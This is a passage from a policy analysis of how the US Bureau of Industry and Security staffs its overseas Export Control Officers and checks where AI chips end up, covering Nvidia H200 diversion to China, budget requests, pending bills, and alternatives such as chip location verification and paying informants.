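Hong Kong could be a large part of the officers' work. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) estimated in November that 600,000 H200s were waiting there for onward shipment. That figure is somewhat doubtful, since it equals the full allowances of six companies and came only four months after Kessler described the total as tiny. Even a tenth of it would leave one officer to track 60,000 chips at a stage when they are easy to move.

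On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips already delivered still need checking. There appears to be no public record of an end-use check on a licensed H200 buyer in China in 2026, and the most recent mainland checks that BIS has described seem to predate August 2023. This is weak evidence that none took place, because BIS rarely announces individual visits. Lutnick is due to testify publicly about Nvidia's exports to China on December 17, 2026.

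### The university in Xi'an

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000), according to the Reuters investigation *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026). A little-known Chinese company, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, sold the cards, which were for the university's management school.

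The evidence is a procurement notice on the university's website. As EconoTimes points out, the notice names the supplier and the price but doesn't show that the cards arrived or where they came from. The cards probably did arrive, because Chinese law requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can fill the order before announcing the result.

Two cards provide very little computing power. The university's rental contracts matter more, and Baptista found five of them from 2026. In January its cybersecurity school paid about 441,000 yuan for each of two contracts, roughly what the management school paid for a single card. Each contract gave the school seven months' use of a server with eight H200s. The contracts covered fine-tuning AI models and reinforcement learning, both ways of training a model further. Another institute at the university rented at least 24 older A100 chips for structural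 and fluid-dynamics simulations.

The January dates make it unlikely that the rented H200s were licensed exports to China. The H200 policy took effect in the middle of that month, and Kessler was still describing exports as minimal in July. The chips may have been smuggled, or located in another country where the supplier could obtain them legally. The records contain little about where the servers were.

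The Beijing officers could probably do little about any of this. MOFCOM would have to approve a visit to a university that works for the Chinese military, and the 60-day threat is useless against a buyer that has been on the Entity List for 25 years. BIS could still act against the suppliers. Baptista identified sellers to several Chinese universities from 26 public procurement and corporate records, which BIS's analysts can read in Washington without MOFCOM's approval.

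## Who wants to expand the program, and what would more officers change?

BIS, the White House and members of both parties in Congress want more Export Control Officers. The largest current proposal would raise the number from 25 to 65. Each extra officer would add very roughly 100 end-use checks a year, at a cost of $650,000 to $1.3 million. The money would probably do the most good in Southeast Asia and Brazil, where BIS now vets chip buyers with few or no officers nearby. It would do the least in mainland China, where MOFCOM controls access.

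### The Senate subcommittee's case

*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* argues in detail for expanding the program. The December 2024 report, by Democratic staff of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations under Senator Richard Blumenthal, mainly covers ordinary chips that end up in Russian weapons, but the same officers check AI chips.

The staff found that BIS's budget for its core export control work had stayed essentially flat since 2010, after adjusting for inflation. American exports grew by 58% between 2010 and 2023, and BIS's annual licensing workload rose from about 20,000 licenses in 2012 to over 40,000 in 2023. The bureau's entire budget was $191 million.

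GAO gives a less bleak picture. It found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, while funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Prices rose by about a third over those years, so the bureau as a whole grew even after inflation. Both findings can be right, because some of the new money paid for an office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains, which is not core export control work. GAO also found that BIS has no long-term workforce plan and works out its staffing needs one budget at a time, which makes it hard to judge whether 65 officers is the right number.

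According to the subcommittee, BIS covers countries without an officer nearby with "Sentinel" teams, pairs of agents who fly in and do 25 to 30 quick checks in a week. Sentinel had no budget line, so BIS paid for the trips out of other funds and could check companies in such a country only every two or three years.

Four American chipmakers' combined exports to Armenia were nearly 12 times as high in 2023 as in 2021, and public reports had already named the country as a route to Russia. But of the 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion that BIS did in fiscal 2022 and 2023, only five were in Armenia and none were in Georgia, another suspected route. BIS officials told the staff they could and would do significantly more checks if they could hire more officers.

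The staff blamed more than a lack of money. BIS had reviewed the compliance plans of only four semiconductor-related companies between fiscal 2022 and May 2024, although it had the power to demand much more. Its core computer systems dated from 2006, and a search could miss a company because of a misplaced period. BIS estimated that fixing its technology would cost about $100 million. More officers would produce more findings, but analysts in Washington have to be able to retrieve those findings later.

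### What has happened to the budget

Reports of BIS budget cuts from spring 2025 are out of date. On March 24 of that year, the White House budget office halted $20 million in emergency funding, or 10.5% of the bureau's budget, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* (April 2). By May the administration was asking for a large increase.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested $303 million in its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025), up from $191 million. The House Appropriations Committee put the full amount in its bill in July 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). Congress approved a 23% increase, with several million dollars set aside for semiconductor enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.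 That raised the budget to $235 million and gave BIS about two-fifths of the increase it wanted.

BIS seems to have prioritized overseas posts. It requested 226 new enforcement positions, but the enforcement branch grew by only 52, from 247 in fiscal 2024 to 299. Overseas posts rose from 12 to 25, an increase of 13 against the 18 requested. Some of those 25 posts may still be empty.

BIS wants $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, according to Torres (2026). The enforcement branch would get $301 million of that, up from $122 million. Kessler was still asking Congress for the money on July 14, 2026, less than three months before the fiscal year began. If Congress again grants two-fifths of the requested increase, BIS's budget will rise by about $85 million from 2026, instead of $215 million.

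Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). This is a weak argument for officers abroad, because penalties vary too much from year to year to reliably cover salaries, and an officer who finds an empty warehouse in Malaysia may have nobody to fine. BIS calculates that each of its agents has generated an average of over $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012, but that includes $1.19 billion from the Chinese telecom company ZTE and $300 million from the disk-drive maker Seagate. In the last fiscal year before the request, civil penalties and criminal fines came to about $11.5 million, or less than $80,000 for each of roughly 150 criminal investigators. Kessler reports that penalties then rose to $324 million in 2025.

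The request has support outside the administration. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had protested the 2025 cuts, urged Congress to fund it (*FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter*, 2026). Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that questioned Kessler, backed the previous year's request, though she warned that export controls alone wouldn't win the AI race (Axios). The Megaspeed affair has added pressure from both parties. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on December 3, 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that "our national security was jeopardized", and Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let Nvidia's chief executive put it at risk (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

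### The proposals

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) interest in adding officers is fairly recent. In its *FY2023 BIS Congressional Budget Submission* (2022), BIS proposed cutting $841,000 from the program because five years of records pointed to lower costs. Two years later, in its *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* (2024), it requested money to keep its new posts in Finland and Taiwan and to expand into Latin America.

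| BIS request | Change to overseas staff | Places named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | One analyst; $841,000 less for the officer program | Canada | Analyst now in Ottawa |
| Fiscal 2025 | Six positions, partly to keep existing posts | Finland, Taiwan, Central and South America | Budget stayed at $191 million; Helsinki and Taipei remain |
| Fiscal 2026 | 18 more officers, from 12 to 30 | None | 25 positions by July 2026 |
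| Fiscal 2027 | 40 more officers, from 25 to 65 | None in Kessler's testimony | Awaiting funding on July 14, 2026 |

The best-known bills of 2025 and 2026 deal with other parts of the problem. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would let BIS control foreign customers' use of advanced chips over the internet, but it adds no officers. A June 2026 bill from Senators Kevin Cramer, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, mainly concerns licensing. Bennet (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*, also describes new technical advisory committees and a mandatory review of a 2025 rule against AI chip smuggling. The bill is meant to increase BIS's funding, but Bennet mentions no overseas posts.

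Two other bills, both introduced in spring 2025, would create alternatives to inspection without posting more officers abroad. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants.

Think tanks have also pressed for more enforcement. The Center for a New American Security estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. It recommended more resources for BIS, better technology, and rewards for informants. The estimate is so wide that nobody can tell how well the controls are working, which is a reason to do more checks.

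### Where the officers are needed

BIS's November 2026 rule created new work in five countries, but the listed posts are poorly placed to handle it. The single position in Singapore is the nearest to four of the countries, and the fifth, Brazil, has no office.

An officer who does 100 checks a year could do 25 in each of the four Southeast Asian countries, but only by doing none in Australia and none on controlled products other than AI chips. A single large customer can require many of those checks. Nvidia said it had visited eight data center operators in connection with Megaspeed, and visiting each of them once would take the officer about a month.

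BIS may have to rely on Sentinel teams for checks in Brazil. A visit every two or three years can work for post-shipment verifications, which BIS can group into one trip, but it is much too slow for a pre-license check because the exporter is waiting for an answer. BIS would have to send a team specially, ask other embassy staff to do the check, or decide on the license without a check.

New posts also take a long time to fill. BIS asked for officers in Central and South America in March 2024, and in May 2026 it was still recruiting for a post that might be based in Panama City. Even if Congress funds all 40 officers, few are likely to be at work before 2028 because the pool of qualified agents is small.

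It would be better to post officers first in the countries in the rule. One officer each in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would cost about $2.6 million to $5.3 million a year, or at most 3% of the increase BIS wants for enforcement.

### What one more officer would add

These figures for checks and costs are the author's estimates. With 12 people abroad, BIS completed over 1,440 checks in the last fiscal year before its 2026 request, or about 120 per person. Sentinel teams did 20% of the checks related to Russia. If they did a similar share of all checks, that leaves about 100 per person.

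The cost of each officer is harder to estimate because BIS doesn't publish it. Its 2026 request included $19.5 million for "overseas enforcement", or about $650,000 for each of the 30 officers it hoped to have. The 2025 request included $8 million for six positions, or $1.3 million each. The lower estimate may leave out some embassy costs, and the higher one may include the cost of opening offices. If an officer does 100 checks a year, each check costs between $6,500 and $13,000.

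Sentinel teams work faster than resident officers, completing as many checks in four one-week trips as an officer does in a year. But a team that does five or six checks a day can't spend five hours matching 30 servers to their serial numbers. It can find out that a buyer's office is a vacant storefront, which is often sufficient. A resident officer can return to a suspicious site at short notice, get to know the local police and learn which companies share an owner.

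BIS could combine the two by basing a small regional team with its own travel budget in Singapore. The team could spend a full week at one large data center, which neither a busy officer nor a Sentinel team normally has time to do. For AI chips, such a team would probably be more useful than the same number of officers spread across countries that import few chips.

More visits help only if somebody acts on the results. BIS took 26 months to blacklist Megaspeed after an official saw the boxed chips there, and the Inspector General found similar lapses after checks related to Russia. The 2027 request includes 57 analysts for the office that studies check results, according to Mondaq. If Congress funds only part of the request, those analysts may be a better use of the money than the last 20 or 30 officers requested.

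### Objections

More officers can't carry out checks that a host government doesn't allow. A third officer in Beijing would wait for the same permission from MOFCOM as the first two. For China, BIS might gain more from staff in Washington who can read Chinese procurement records. According to the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a former official told House Foreign Affairs Committee staff that BIS had only one employee proficient in Mandarin while the official worked there.

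The objection is much weaker in Southeast Asia. Singapore's police joined BIS agents on their 2025 visit to Megaspeed, and a check in Singapore has featured in an American prosecution. In August 2025, the Justice Department charged two people with sending AI chips to China through ALX Solutions, a California company that had failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The firm also advises data center businesses to require cooperation with end-use checks in their contracts. A supplier could then cut off a customer that turned an officer away, even if local law gave the officer no right to enter.

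Critics can also object, correctly, that a single visit shows only whether the chips are there that day. But diverted chips seldom come back, so a second visit six months later has a good chance of revealing that they are gone. Extra officers would help most by making these repeat visits, though they would still often discover the loss only after the chips had reached China.

Exporters have a different complaint, that honest companies could face more investigations without getting clearer rules or faster answers. Mondaq points out that BIS's statement on the 2027 budget includes nothing about building up licensing, outreach or guidance. A former senior BIS agent argued in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025) that a bigger budget would pay for outreach too. Teaching foreign companies the rules is part of an overseas officer's job.

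That reply is only a partial answer. Kessler asked for $11.7 million and 38 positions for the branch that handles licensing, but he described the new staff as engineers and technical experts who would support enforcement. The November 2026 rule will bring in license applications from five more countries. More officers could speed up the checks on those buyers, but the applications will still be delayed if BIS has too few people to decide them.

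### Alternatives to sending an officer

Chips can help prove where they are. In one method, a server at a known location sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. Hainan, in China's far south, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China.

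The Chip Security Act would require some form of location verification. This would check thousands of chips every day, which no number of officers could do. But a chip in a sealed box can't respond, and a smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could use another machine to respond in its place. Officers would still have to visit the sites where chips had stopped responding, but they would have a much better idea of where to look.

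Nvidia announced its own measures on November 30, 2026, days before Huang testified. It will require "neo-clouds", companies that rent out computing power, to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of the people using its advanced chips, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026), an Al Jazeera report. The tool addresses remote use, which an officer in a server room can't see. This approach is weak because Nvidia profits from the sales it is policing, and Bloomberg found that its figures for Megaspeed were far too low. BIS should treat the tool's records as leads and check a sample itself. The Senate subcommittee's staff recommended a more independent approach, with outside reviewers regularly examining chip companies' export control plans.

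Host governments can stop shipments at the border, which American officers can't do. Malaysia's export permit gives its authorities a legal reason to stop a shipment of chips. If Malaysia also required a permit to import chips, both governments would have a count of those that should still be in the country. But Malaysia wants data center investment, so it may not enforce the permits as strictly as Washington would like.

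Informants may be the cheapest addition to the program. A warehouse worker who sees crates leave at night knows more than an officer who visits once a year. BIS's proposed 2026 appropriation language already covers "awards of compensation to informers", and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a regular program that pays them a share of the fines. Paying informants from fines works well when the violator is an American company with money to pay. But a tip about a shell company in Kuala Lumpur might lead to no fine, so a program aimed at AI chips would need to pay for information that leads BIS to missing chips, whether or not anyone is fined.
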